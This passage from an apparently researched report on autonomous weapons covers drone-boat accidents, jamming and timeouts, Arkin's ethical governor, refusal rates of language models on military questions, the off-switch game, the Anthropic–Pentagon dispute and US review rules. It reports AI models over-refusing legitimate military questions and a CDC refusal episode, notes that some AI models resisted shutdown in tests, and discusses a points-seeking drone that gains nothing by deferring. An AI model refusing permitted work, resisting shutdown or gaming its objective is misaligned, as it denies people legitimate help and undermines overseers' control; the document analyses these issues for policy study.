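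A collision followed in July, during another Navy test off California. Reuters reported in August 2025 that one drone boat stalled and, while officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second struck its side and vaulted over its deck. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes footage of the first boat adrift as the other approached at high speed. The stalled boat was in what might pass for a safe state, but that did not prevent the collision. A stopped vessel needs a way to warn others, preferably one with its own power supply, and the others need to respond to the warning.

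In June a boat had the opposite failure and started when it should have stayed idle. An extract from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, published as Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), describes support vessels towing drone boats out to sea with their autonomy switched off. An operator on the dock accidentally sent a message that disabled one boat's safety lock, and its autonomy mode came on. The software required the boat to stay 80 metres from all other objects, so it sped away from the towboat while still tied to it, capsizing the towboat and throwing its captain into the water. The drone then turned back towards the towboat, for reasons that remain unclear, and another captain steered between it and the person in the water. A third crew rescued the towboat captain, who was not seriously injured.

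A rule to keep 80 metres away from everything is sensible on the open sea, but it made the boat pull against the vessel towing it. A single mistaken remote message could also remove the lock. The drone boats later received a physical button to block such messages and a prominent display of their current mode.

An enemy can also capture a weapon that has stopped. In September 2026 Iran claimed to have captured an American underwater drone, an older Anduril Dive-LD, near the Strait of Hormuz. The drone was already "dead in the water", according to Vincent (2026), in *U.S. military's Anduril Dive-LD drone was 'dead in the water'*. Capture can expose data as well as hardware, as happened with the unencrypted computers in Russia's crashed Molniya drones. An explosive self-destruct charge could prevent this but would endanger a recovery crew.

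### When jamming triggers the stop

Soldiers can object that an enemy with a jammer can switch off a weapon that stops whenever it loses its link. They may also stop using such a weapon. Hall, then an autonomy analyst for the US Joint Staff, argues in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (2017) that forces will not use a weapon unless they trust it to do what it should when it should.

A remote stop command adds another vulnerability, because an enemy might try to forge it. Hall warns that a cyber-attack could disable a weapon or, in the worst case, take control of it. According to Defense One, the risk grows with autonomy because an intruder would need to change only the weapon's higher-level instructions, which the weapon could then carry out on its own.

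Authentication is the usual defence against forged commands. The operator's equipment and the weapon share a secret key, which the equipment uses to calculate a short code for each message. The weapon repeats the calculation and ignores any message whose code does not match. Messages are also numbered so that the weapon can reject a real command that an enemy has recorded and sent again. If each weapon has its own key, capturing one does not expose the others' keys. Whoever holds the keys can stop the weapons, so an army has to decide whether the supplier should hold them.

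A Department of Defense directive requires protection against tampering and cyber-attack in proportion to the harm that unauthorised interference could cause. It also calls for people to be able to "disengage or deactivate" deployed systems that show unintended behaviour, but it does not explain how to do this when messages cannot reach the system.

Authentication can't solve the problem of jamming, because a jammed weapon receives no commands, real or forged. A weapon can also lose contact for other reasons. An uncrewed surface vessel first sailed with a US carrier strike group in October 2026, and Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* asks what would happen to such vessels if the ship controlling them were lost. A vessel's onboard systems may not be able to distinguish that loss from jamming.

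One compromise is a timeout, which lets a weapon keep attacking for a set period after it last receives a message. Suppose the operator's equipment sends a message every two seconds and partial jamming lets one in ten through at random. With a one-minute timeout, each drone would stop attacking about eight times an hour. A two-minute timeout would reduce this to about once in three hours, and a four-minute timeout to about once in 1,700 hours. But if the enemy jammed every message, 20 drones that each struck once every 30 seconds could make 160 unsupervised strikes before the four-minute timeout expired, provided they had enough ammunition.

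How much the army loses when its drones hold fire depends on what they are for. In the earlier example, a weapon was about to make 1,000 strikes, ten of them wrongful, and a supervisor stopped eight wrongful strikes and about 50 correct ones. For the drone hunting trucks near a town, a wrongful strike did 99 times as much harm as a correct strike did good. With *B* as the value of a correct strike, the supervised mission is worth about

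940*B* − 2 × 99*B* = 742*B*

Without the supervisor, it is worth

990*B* − 10 × 99*B* = 0

Holding fire is also worth zero, so the army loses nothing by stopping. It already lost 742*B* when the jammer removed the supervisor. For a weapon that defends a ship, a wrongful strike might do only as much harm as a correct one does good. Continuing without supervision would then be worth 980*B*, and a stop triggered by jamming would lose all of that. The military objection is therefore much stronger for missile defence than for attacks near civilians.

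Commanders can also set limits before launch that do not depend on the link. If they permit each of 20 drones to make two strikes within 15 minutes, the group can make no more than 40 strikes even if the enemy jams the radio, and the drones don't have to stop early when jammed. A clock and a counter on board can enforce these limits without the satellite signals that a limit on area may need.

Commanders cannot change a time limit after the drones lose contact. If the drones are allowed to attack for 15 minutes after losing contact and a ceasefire begins one minute later, they could keep attacking for up to 14 more minutes. With a six-hour limit, they could continue for nearly six hours. A commander who expects jamming therefore has a reason to set a short limit, even if that means launching more drones later.

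## When the weapon declines to act

A commander who gives drones a short time limit wants them to stop when it expires, but it would be alarming if one stopped halfway through with a charged battery, a working link and a launcher in view. One possible reason is that part of its software blocked the order. Whether this is a fault or a safeguard depends on which part blocked the order, who put it there and whether the order was lawful.

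### Aborts, vetoes and learned refusals

An abort designed into the weapon is part of its assigned behaviour. A drone that breaks off its attack when a bus enters the target area is following an instruction that its commander accepted before launch. Testers can stage this situation on a range, and the commander can plan for it.

A rule-based veto can block an attack that the commander has specifically ordered. People write a rule, such as "no attacks within 200 metres of a hospital", and software applies it to every proposed attack. The weapon's log can record which rule blocked an attack, and anyone with access can look up that rule.

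A model learns to refuse from examples of requests that it should decline, rather than from a written rule. It generalises from these examples to requests that nobody considered, and it can get this wrong, much as an image detector can misjudge an unfamiliar vehicle. It may mistake a gunner's question about the effects of a shell for a bomb-maker's and refuse to answer, and changing a few words of the question may change the response. Testers can only sample this behaviour, and their results hold only for orders like those in the test.

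The remedies differ too. Engineers can edit a bad rule in minutes, but correcting a learned refusal usually means retraining and retesting the model.

Learned refusals occur mainly in language models. The image detector on a cheap attack drone is not trained to refuse orders. Learned refusals would become a problem for weapons if an army used a language model to turn orders into missions or to choose among targets.

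### Ronald Arkin's ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology used US Army funding to design a rule-based veto called the "ethical governor". They named it after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. Arkin argues that autonomous weapons could eventually behave more ethically than human soldiers.

The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out. It works as follows:

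1. The weapon's controller proposes an attack.
2. The governor turns sensor readings, maps and mission details into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark".
3. It retrieves the rules that apply. Some are prohibitions from the law of war, which nobody can change without special two-key permission. Others are the mission's rules of engagement, which may forbid an attack or oblige the weapon to make one.
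4. If any prohibition applies, the governor blocks the attack.
5. If no rule obliges the weapon to attack, the governor also blocks it. The absence of a prohibition is not enough.
6. The governor compares the available weapons and release points to find a combination that should destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. If every option does too much harm for the target's military importance, it blocks the attack.
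7. If the attack passes all these checks, the governor lets it go ahead. Otherwise it reports which rule stood in the way.

A separate component, the "responsibility advisor", handles human overrides. According to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, it includes a "negative override" that lets a person stop an attack the governor would allow. A positive override permits an attack the governor has blocked, but the operator must accept responsibility, and the system records who did so.

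Arkin's team tested the governor on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside the zone where it had permission to attack. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy was near a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and it allowed the attack.

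The second result shows that the governor enforces a trade-off people have chosen. Its settings rank a target's military importance from 1 to 5. It allows no collateral damage at level 1 and even "high" damage at level 5, as long as no prohibition applies. The team called these values hypothetical, but any real version would need something similar. A commander who entered 5 for every target would remove much of the protection without using the override, so nobody would have to accept responsibility for it.

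### Facts the sensors may not supply

The simulation's input to the governor identified the people in the cemetery as enemy soldiers. A real drone would have to identify them from its sensor data, and they might be civilian mourners. Arkin's team acknowledged that their design assumes weapons will be able to identify targets accurately and measure their own uncertainty.

Some of the facts are easy to supply, because a long-standing hospital is on the map and engineers can calculate a bomb's blast radius. It is much harder to tell whether someone is surrendering. In that case, the governor's procedure has the weapon request that friendly forces take the person prisoner, but only if another part of the system detects the surrender.

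Missing information makes the governor more cautious only in some cases. If it cannot establish that a target is an enemy, it blocks the attack. But its rule about hospitals applies only to buildings reported as hospitals. If doctors set up a hospital in a school last week and nobody updated the map, the governor treats the building as an ordinary school and does not apply the hospital rule.

Suppose the maps and sensors register 90 per cent of hospitals. Out of 100 proposed attacks that would hit a hospital, a rule that blocks attacks on registered hospitals stops 90 and lets ten through, even if its logic is perfect. Designers could instead require proof that no hospital is nearby before the weapon attacks. The weapon would make fewer such mistakes, but it might be unable to attack anything where the maps were out of date.

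The objection is therefore strongest for rules about people and weakest for rules about mapped places. Even when the governor fails to prevent a wrongful attack, investigators can use its record to see which statements it relied on and look for the false or missing one. A neural network that makes the whole decision at once may not leave a record that is as easy to check.

### How often language models refuse

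In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) tested 31 public models on 221 questions written by US Army veterans. Refusal rates ranged from 25.8 per cent for DeepSeek R1 to 98.2 per cent for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Some models also gave vague answers or changed the subject, and one did so 21.3 per cent of the time.

The veterans deliberately chose questions that a model was likely to refuse, so these rates do not show how often models refuse ordinary military requests. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which sells military language models and benefits if general-purpose ones look unsuitable. However, the company's own EdgeRunner 20B, which it had adapted from a public model for military use, refused 96.7 per cent of the questions, almost the same as the public model's 97.0 per cent.

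A change of settings can affect how often a model refuses more than military training does. Grok 4.1 Fast refused 41.6 per cent of the questions when it answered directly and 83.3 per cent when it reasoned first. An army that turned on reasoning to get better plans could double the number of refusals by accident.

Models refused far less often in *ARMOR 2025* (2026), which tests whether they answer questions about military rules correctly. The highest refusal rate it lists is 1.7 per cent. DeepSeek R1 refused 1.3 per cent of these questions, compared with about a quarter of the veterans' questions. The contrast is even greater for GPT-5 Mini, which averaged 94.3 per cent correct answers on *ARMOR 2025* but refused 94.7 per cent of the veterans' questions. A refusal rate is therefore of little use for judging a model without a description of the questions.

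Even rare refusals can disrupt a mission. If planning a mission takes 20 requests and each has an independent 1.7 per cent chance of being refused, the chance of at least one refusal is 29 per cent. *ARMOR 2025* also reports that refusals tend to concentrate on high-consequence questions, such as when soldiers may open fire or how they should treat detainees.

Both studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. The models were also answering questions, not controlling weapons. An army that wanted to use a model in a weapon would need to measure how often the model refused its orders, and repeat the test after every update.

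### Unlawful orders and the chain of command

Soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly criminal orders. An officer who wants to massacre villagers needs other people to help, and some of them may refuse or report the plan. Drones that carry out every order would remove this obstacle, and a weapon that refused unlawful orders could restore some of it. This is the best argument for building refusal into weapons. The weapon would not need a conscience, and in some cases a rule against attacking marked hospitals would be enough.

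The opposing argument is that only people in the chain of command should decide, because they can be held to account. A court can punish a soldier who wrongly refuses or wrongly obeys an order, but it cannot punish a model. A learned refusal may also reflect what a company's staff thought a chatbot should say to the public, which would give them influence over military operations that no government granted. An enemy who discovered what made a weapon refuse could try to recreate those conditions.

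In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive on AI in national security, President Trump describes public trust in the military as "rooted in an unbroken chain of command and accountability". But the memorandum defines the chain of command as serving "a lawful objective". On that definition, someone who orders a massacre is not exercising legitimate command, so the two sides can agree that a weapon should not carry out the order, even though they disagree about whether a machine should make that judgement.

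Most of a machine's refusals may be wrong, because unlawful orders are probably rare. Suppose one order in 1,000 is unlawful, and a model refuses 95 per cent of unlawful orders and 2 per cent of lawful ones. Out of 100,000 orders, it refuses 95 of the 100 unlawful ones but also 1,998 lawful ones, so only about one refusal in 22 is correct. Soldiers would soon learn to treat refusals as faults, and some of the lawful orders it refused might have protected people under attack.

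The same model would be more useful if it paused on doubtful orders and sent them to a second officer. This would partly satisfy both sides, because a person would still decide but an unlawful order would face another check. It would not stop two officers willing to commit a crime, but their names would be on record. The record would deter them only if someone outside their unit read it.

Written rules are better than learned refusals for deciding when a weapon should decline to act, because an armed force can choose the rules itself, test them and explain them to the people who will use the weapon. A model trained to detect suspicious orders might still flag some that the rules don't cover, but it is then better for the weapon to ask a person than to cancel the attack.

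### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple model to show why a machine might benefit from asking a human before it acts. A robot can act without allowing human intervention, switch itself off, or wait while a human decides whether to switch it off. Its goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain whether its proposed action would achieve that.

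Suppose a drone believes that a strike has a 0.9 probability of being worth +10 and a 0.1 probability of being worth −40. If it acts alone, the average result is

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5

Switching itself off yields 0. If it defers to a human who always judges correctly, the good strikes go ahead and the bad ones do not, so the average is

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

Real people make mistakes. If the human misjudges a share *e* of both good and bad strikes, deferring yields

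9(1 − *e*) − 4*e* = 9 − 13*e*

Deferring is better than acting alone only if *e* is below 4/13, or about 31 per cent. In an earlier example, a supervisor stopped 5 per cent of correct strikes and missed 20 per cent of wrongful ones. Deferring to that supervisor would yield 7.75, compared with 5 from acting alone.

Waiting also has a cost, since a launcher may drive away or fire. If the delay costs an average of *d* per decision, deferring is better only while

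*e* < (4 − *d*)/13

With a delay penalty of 2, a human improves on the weapon acting alone only if the human's error rate is below about 15 per cent. With a penalty of 4 or more, which is plausible in missile defence, even a human who makes no errors is no improvement.

The game also shows when asking a human is better than refusing. If the strike has only a 0.7 probability of being good, acting alone yields −5 and refusing yields 0. Deferring to a human who makes no errors yields 7, and deferring remains better than refusing until the human's error rate reaches about 37 per cent. A weapon that is uncertain about an order should therefore usually ask if its link works and the delay would do little harm, and hold fire if it cannot ask.

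An overconfident weapon underestimates the benefit of deferring to a human. Suppose the drone in the first example estimates the probability of a good strike at 0.99 when it is really 0.9. By its estimate, acting alone yields an expected 9.5 and deferring to a human with a 10 per cent error rate yields about 8.9, so it acts. At the true probability, acting yields an expected 5 and deferring would have yielded 7.7.

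Later work relaxes the assumptions of the off-switch game. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of robot beliefs and human irrationality, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) considers players who have different information. This matters for weapons because an operator with a poor video link may reject a good strike or approve a bad one. The drone would then need to send the evidence behind its request, which takes time and bandwidth.

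A machine has no incentive to defer to its operator if its only goal is to collect points. The drone in Colonel Hamilton's thought experiment had no uncertainty about its score, so letting the operator veto a strike could only lower that score. Some AI models have resisted shutdown in tests, so designers cannot rely on a capable system to accept an off switch.

### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

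A supplier can also decline a military use of its product. In 2026 this led to a legal dispute between Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, and the Department of Defense, also now called the Department of War. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how the dispute developed.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the defence department prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department asked the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two.

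On weapons, the company mainly argued that its training and testing showed Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be. On surveillance, it argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. It also said that giving up these limits would contradict its founding purpose. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the department makes military decisions and offered to help it switch to another supplier.

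The department objected to a private company restricting lawful operations. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers would never hold "veto power" over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, argued in a memorandum that Anthropic might also endanger security by disabling Claude or changing its behaviour during a military operation. Michael later said the company's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to the limits. If so, the department had a strong practical objection, because a commander under attack cannot wait for a supplier's approval. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

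Anthropic refused the new terms on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that the department would designate the company a "supply chain risk" and barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

The courts have reached different conclusions under different laws. On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. It also rejected the idea that Anthropic could sabotage a deployed model. The company could not see the department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down, and its limits on use were set only by contract. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

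On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a 2018 law on supply chain security. The majority found "ample support" for the department's decision, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority held that balancing the risks of new technology was Hegseth's responsibility. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling creates uncertainty for other contractors.

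Both sides relied on Claude's unpredictability. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that two judges at the appeal hearing suggested it could justify the department's concern, and that one of them called the model "a fundamental black box". Anthropic had used much the same point to argue that Claude should not control lethal weapons by itself. Unpredictability is a good reason for caution about any such model, so the government's case for excluding only this supplier depends on its distrust of Anthropic.

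On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not yet decided.

The dispute was about contract terms, and no weapon had declined to fire. But the government's lawyers also cited a 2025 episode in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The agency was using the commercial version, not the one for national security users. Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to fix the problem, and the court saw no sign that the agency suspected malice. A refusal that makes sense for the public can unintentionally hinder a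 government expert.

### Who may disable a weapon after delivery

Trump signed NSPM-11 in June 2026, while the dispute was in court. Besides ordering a revision of Directive 3000.09, it addresses the fear that a supplier could switch off a system in wartime. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that US personnel depend on "without Federal Government knowledge and approval".

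The clause covers the capability as well as its use, so a supplier that kept a remote kill switch could not comply just by promising never to use it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can normally turn the model off, so the government may need to control the servers or install its own copy. The wording leaves some doubt about whether a supplier with government approval could disable a system or only modify it.

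It is also unclear how the clause applies to learned refusals. A supplier that trains a model to decline certain orders has arguably prevented some uses of it, even if the supplier can't alter the model after delivery. But the government can test the model before accepting it, and can reject it. The memorandum also requires systems to be "steerable", meaning that people can shape their internal behaviour to pursue given objectives. A veto that the military wrote itself would meet that requirement, but a refusal that it could not change would fit poorly with it.

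Suppliers have a financial reason to comply. The memorandum directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly violate its policies, including subcontractors. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the policies to become contract requirements, according to its client note *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026).

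Removing the supplier's access prevents an enemy who hacks the company from using that access to disable a whole fleet. It also prevents unapproved updates from replacing software that testers have checked. But the supplier may be the first to discover a dangerous fault, perhaps because another customer reports it. Under NSPM-11, the company could warn the government but could not stop the weapons itself, so armed drones could keep flying with a known fault until officials responded. The memorandum sets no deadline for acting on such a warning, so contracts would have to set one.

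## What rules require of weapons that change or cannot be stopped

A contract can require a supplier to report a fault, but government rules determine whether an army may field the weapon and when officials must review it again. The US rules are detailed enough to show where they do and don't work for a weapon that changes.

### The duty to end an engagement

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons, even those that no operator can call back. The Congressional Research Service explains that people need not control the weapon manually. They can exercise their judgment before launch by deciding how, when, where and why to use it.

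This makes the limits they set before launch very important. Under the directive, testing and training must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within the time, area and other constraints its commander intended. If the weapon cannot do so, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing. A drone without a radio link can only end the engagement.

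The department gives no figure for sufficient confidence, so an official could decide that a drone meets the standard whether it ignores its limits on one flight in 100 or one in 10,000. The 1996 protocol on mines does set a figure, allowing no more than one mine in 1,000 to stay live after 120 days.

The department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive applies to weapons, require designers to provide the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The principle does not specify whether a person must be able to do this or an onboard device is enough. It also leaves unclear whether a "deployed system" is one drone in flight or every drone of that type. Under the second reading, grounding the fleet after a wrongful strike might count as deactivation, though it would come too late for the people already hit. The definition of an operator-supervised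 weapon is stricter, because the operator must be able to intervene before the damage becomes unacceptable.

### Two rounds of approval

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

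Before development, the officials check that the design includes limits on time and area and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that test plans and a preliminary legal review exist. Before fielding, they look for evidence that the weapon works, that operators understand it and know how to deactivate its functions, and that developers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. They must also confirm that someone will monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, incoming data and use. This may be the most valuable check for an adaptive weapon, because the others cover the weapon only as it was when it was approved.

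Four categories do not need the senior approvals:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, if their targets are equipment and not people
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against equipment
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jammers

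These weapons must still meet the directive's rules on design and testing. There is a good case for exempting missile defence, because delay can lead to heavy losses on a ship or base under attack. But a Patriot battery in automatic mode broadly fits the second category, and supervision did not prevent such batteries from shooting down a US Navy jet in 2003.

The department added the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles in 2023. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that the change made it easier to develop an armed robot dog. The exemption depends on what the army intends the weapon to target, so a robot that mistakes a person for equipment could have entered service without senior approval.

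The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior approvals in cases of "urgent military need". The design and testing rules still apply, but the directive sets no limit on how long a waiver can last. Congress now requires the department to notify it of every waiver and to report each year, until the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons the department has approved and deployed. The public learns much less, and when DefenseScoop (2023) asked about reviews, a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss any particular weapon.

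### When a weapon has changed enough

A modified version of an approved weapon needs both approvals again if it "substantially" differs in one of five respects and the difference takes it outside what officials approved. For the drone that hunts missile launchers, the changes might look like this:

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Algorithms | Developers replace the detector with a new type of neural network |
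| Mission | Commanders want the drone to guard a convoy |
| Surroundings | The army moves the drone from woodland to a town |
| Targets | Developers add supply trucks to the target list |
| Expected enemy countermeasures | The enemy starts using inflatable launchers |

The last change can happen without anyone touching the drone. The rule on new approvals covers modified versions, so it may not apply to an unmodified drone that meets a new decoy. The department's monitoring duty should then lead to more tests. Commanders also have to use each weapon in line with its testing and approval, so they cannot freely send a drone approved for woodland into a town.

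The directive does not define "substantially", but it does set the version that officials approved as the point of comparison. This matters for a weapon that changes in small steps. In the earlier example of drift, each update raised a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent by a twentieth of its current value. If officials treat a doubling as substantial, the 15th update exceeds that threshold, with a rate of about 2.1 per cent. With an update every two weeks, that takes 30 weeks.

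How soon a changing weapon needs a new review also depends on how broadly it was first approved. A drone approved for "missile launchers in woodland" will need one much sooner than a drone approved for "military vehicles". Broad approval saves time but requires evidence covering far more situations. Officials could instead approve a weapon with measurable limits on how it may change. For example, they might allow retraining as long as the target list stays the same and the false-alarm rate stays below 2 per cent on a fixed set of images that developers never see. Updates within those limits would need only testing, and any others would go back to the senior officials.

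Learning during a mission fits this procedure badly, because the procedure starts when somebody proposes a weapon or a modification. An official can ask about a retrained model before its release date, but a drone that adjusts itself in flight has no such date. On a strict reading, the drone might need two new approvals after every flight that changed it substantially, which is unworkable. A looser reading treats the learning method itself as the approved algorithm, so the drone never counts as changed, however differently it behaves.

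The strict reading is safer, because what a model has learned determines what it attacks. An army could make this reading workable by retraining its drones only between missions, so that officials can review each new version.

### The 2026 revision

The White House memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and required a review every year after that. No updated text was publicly known by early December. The department must tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days, but telling them does not make the change public, so the lack of news does not prove that the department missed the deadline.

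The memorandum gives some idea of what a new version must contain. AI systems must be steerable, so that people can shape their internal behaviour towards given objectives. They must also be controllable, which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed".

Neither definition guarantees that anyone can stop a weapon in time. If a second drone films the wreckage and developers retrain the model the following week, they have monitored the outcome and taken corrective action. A weapon can also be fully steerable but have a badly stated objective, as when a drone that collects points by hitting burnt-out launchers is following the objective its designers gave it. An updated directive could address the problem of delay by stating how quickly a correction must take effect and who must be able to order it.

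The memorandum defines robustness more strictly, requiring a system to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside its intended operating conditions. A weapon may perform best in such conditions by holding fire, so testers would need a measure that counts this as good performance.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, worried that a hurried revision would weaken existing safeguards. He asked how the new version would prevent attacks on friendly forces and whether allies knew about autonomous weapons on their territory. He also raised the possibility of an adversary deliberately triggering an incident so that the host country would restrict US bases or flights. An enemy would then gain far more from tricking a drone into striking an ally's town than from making it waste a bomb on a decoy. Tests against an adaptive enemy should therefore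 include one who tries to make the weapon hit the wrong people.

The revision also has to account for changes in the Pentagon's organisation. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon wants the new command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Its mission includes building uncrewed weapons quickly and making use of "adaptation", and it would have powers like those of a military service. The 2023 directive lists the bodies that must submit weapons for approval and monitor them afterwards: the military departments, Special Operations Command, and the defence agencies and field activities. A new command that buys and modifies its own weapons would need to be on that list.

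### Proposals in Congress

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the review process into law. Changing it would then take an act of Congress, whereas a president or defence secretary can rewrite a directive. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft largely follows a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed and includes substantial parts of another Democratic proposal. The draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI.

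The committee's draft would require weapons to let human operators supervise them and to include a way for people to intervene or end an engagement. The weapons would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. Such records, if recovered, could have shown what the drones in the reported Ukrainian test attacked and why. A central repository would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses may be much more common than wrongful strikes, so they can reveal a fault before it kills someone.

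The draft calls for fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control. This requirement is harder to apply when a drone's communications are jammed, because its operator cannot take control. The drone then needs a fail-safe that works without an operator, such as a timer that blocks further attacks.

The Coons–Reed bill itself, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), differs from the directive in several ways:

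| Subject | Directive of 2023 | Coons–Reed bill |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Three senior officials at each stage | Under secretary for research and engineering at each stage, consulting the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before fielding |
| Duration of approval | No expiry date | Three years |
| Modified versions | New approvals after a substantial change outside the original approval | A "substantially similar variant" counts as approved |
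| Stopping a weapon | The department must provide the ability to deactivate it | Human operators must keep a means of intervening |
| Supervised weapons defending against sudden attacks | No senior approvals, but design and testing rules apply | Exempt from the main policy, design, review and testing requirements |

The expiry date helps with adaptive weapons because it forces another review even if nobody reports a change. But a weapon updated every two weeks would go through 78 versions in the three years before its approval expired. If each version raised the false-alarm rate by a twentieth of its previous value, the rate would grow from 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. Officials would have to compare every version with the one they reviewed, as the directive requires, to catch this increase before the approval expired.

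The bill would weaken safeguards by widening the exemptions. Under the directive, a missile defence system is exempt from the senior approvals but must still undergo realistic tests. The bill would exempt it from the testing requirements too, although other Pentagon rules might still apply.

A further exemption covers weapons that no human continuously monitors. The defence secretary would have to review such a weapon and find it safer and more reliable for its purpose than approved alternatives under continuous supervision. The secretary would then notify the congressional defence committees, any of which could object within 30 days. This comparison is the right test, since a supervisor can sometimes do more harm than good, but it requires a lot of evidence. If the supervised alternative made a wrongful strike once in 1,000 missions, testers would need about 3,000 missions without one to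 show that the unsupervised weapon was no worse.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a proposal by some House members for guidelines on AI that recommends targets or otherwise influences decisions to use force. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include the software that combines sensor data and selects targets. If one targeting program supplies targets to a hundred semi-autonomous weapons, an update after approval could change what all of them attack without anyone modifying a weapon.

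After the committee's June draft, the House passed its own version on 22 July, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated bill on 8 December. Negotiators can drop or rewrite any provision, so the June draft shows what the committee wanted but may not match what becomes law.

### Legal review of a weapon that learns

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states that have joined the protocol to determine whether using a new weapon would be illegal "in some or all circumstances". Each state carries out its own reviews, and no international body approves them. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its Department of Defense requires lawyers to review an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding, and to review any modifications.

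A review can find that a weapon is lawful only under certain conditions. For example, lawyers might conclude that an army may use the launcher-hunting drone in woodland that civilians have left, but not near a town where it would often mistake trucks for launchers. Commanders rely on that conclusion when planning an attack, but must still judge whether each attack is lawful.

If a weapon keeps learning after its legal review, the review's conclusion can become false. Suppose a drone's detector gets better at finding camouflaged launchers but, as a side effect, starts to flag tractors. The drone may now be too dangerous to use over farmland, where the lawyers had allowed it. The commander's legal opinion covers only the drone as it was when reviewed.

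Lawyers could review the limits on what a weapon can learn instead of reviewing everything it learns. They might approve a drone that can learn new routes but cannot change its target list or its threshold for attacking. A run-time monitor could enforce these limits, and the legal conclusion would still hold after many updates. This works less well for the drone's target detector, because retraining can change which objects it classifies as launchers even if "launcher" remains the only entry on the target list. A retrained detector therefore needs new evidence, and probably a new legal opinion if its errors have changed.

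War creates pressure to skip updated legal reviews. The Coons–Reed bill would let the under secretary waive an updated review for longer than a year if the army is deploying the weapon in a conflict or for a compelling national interest. But an adaptive weapon meets the most new conditions in a conflict, and so has the most opportunity to learn something its reviewers did not expect.

### The negotiations in Geneva

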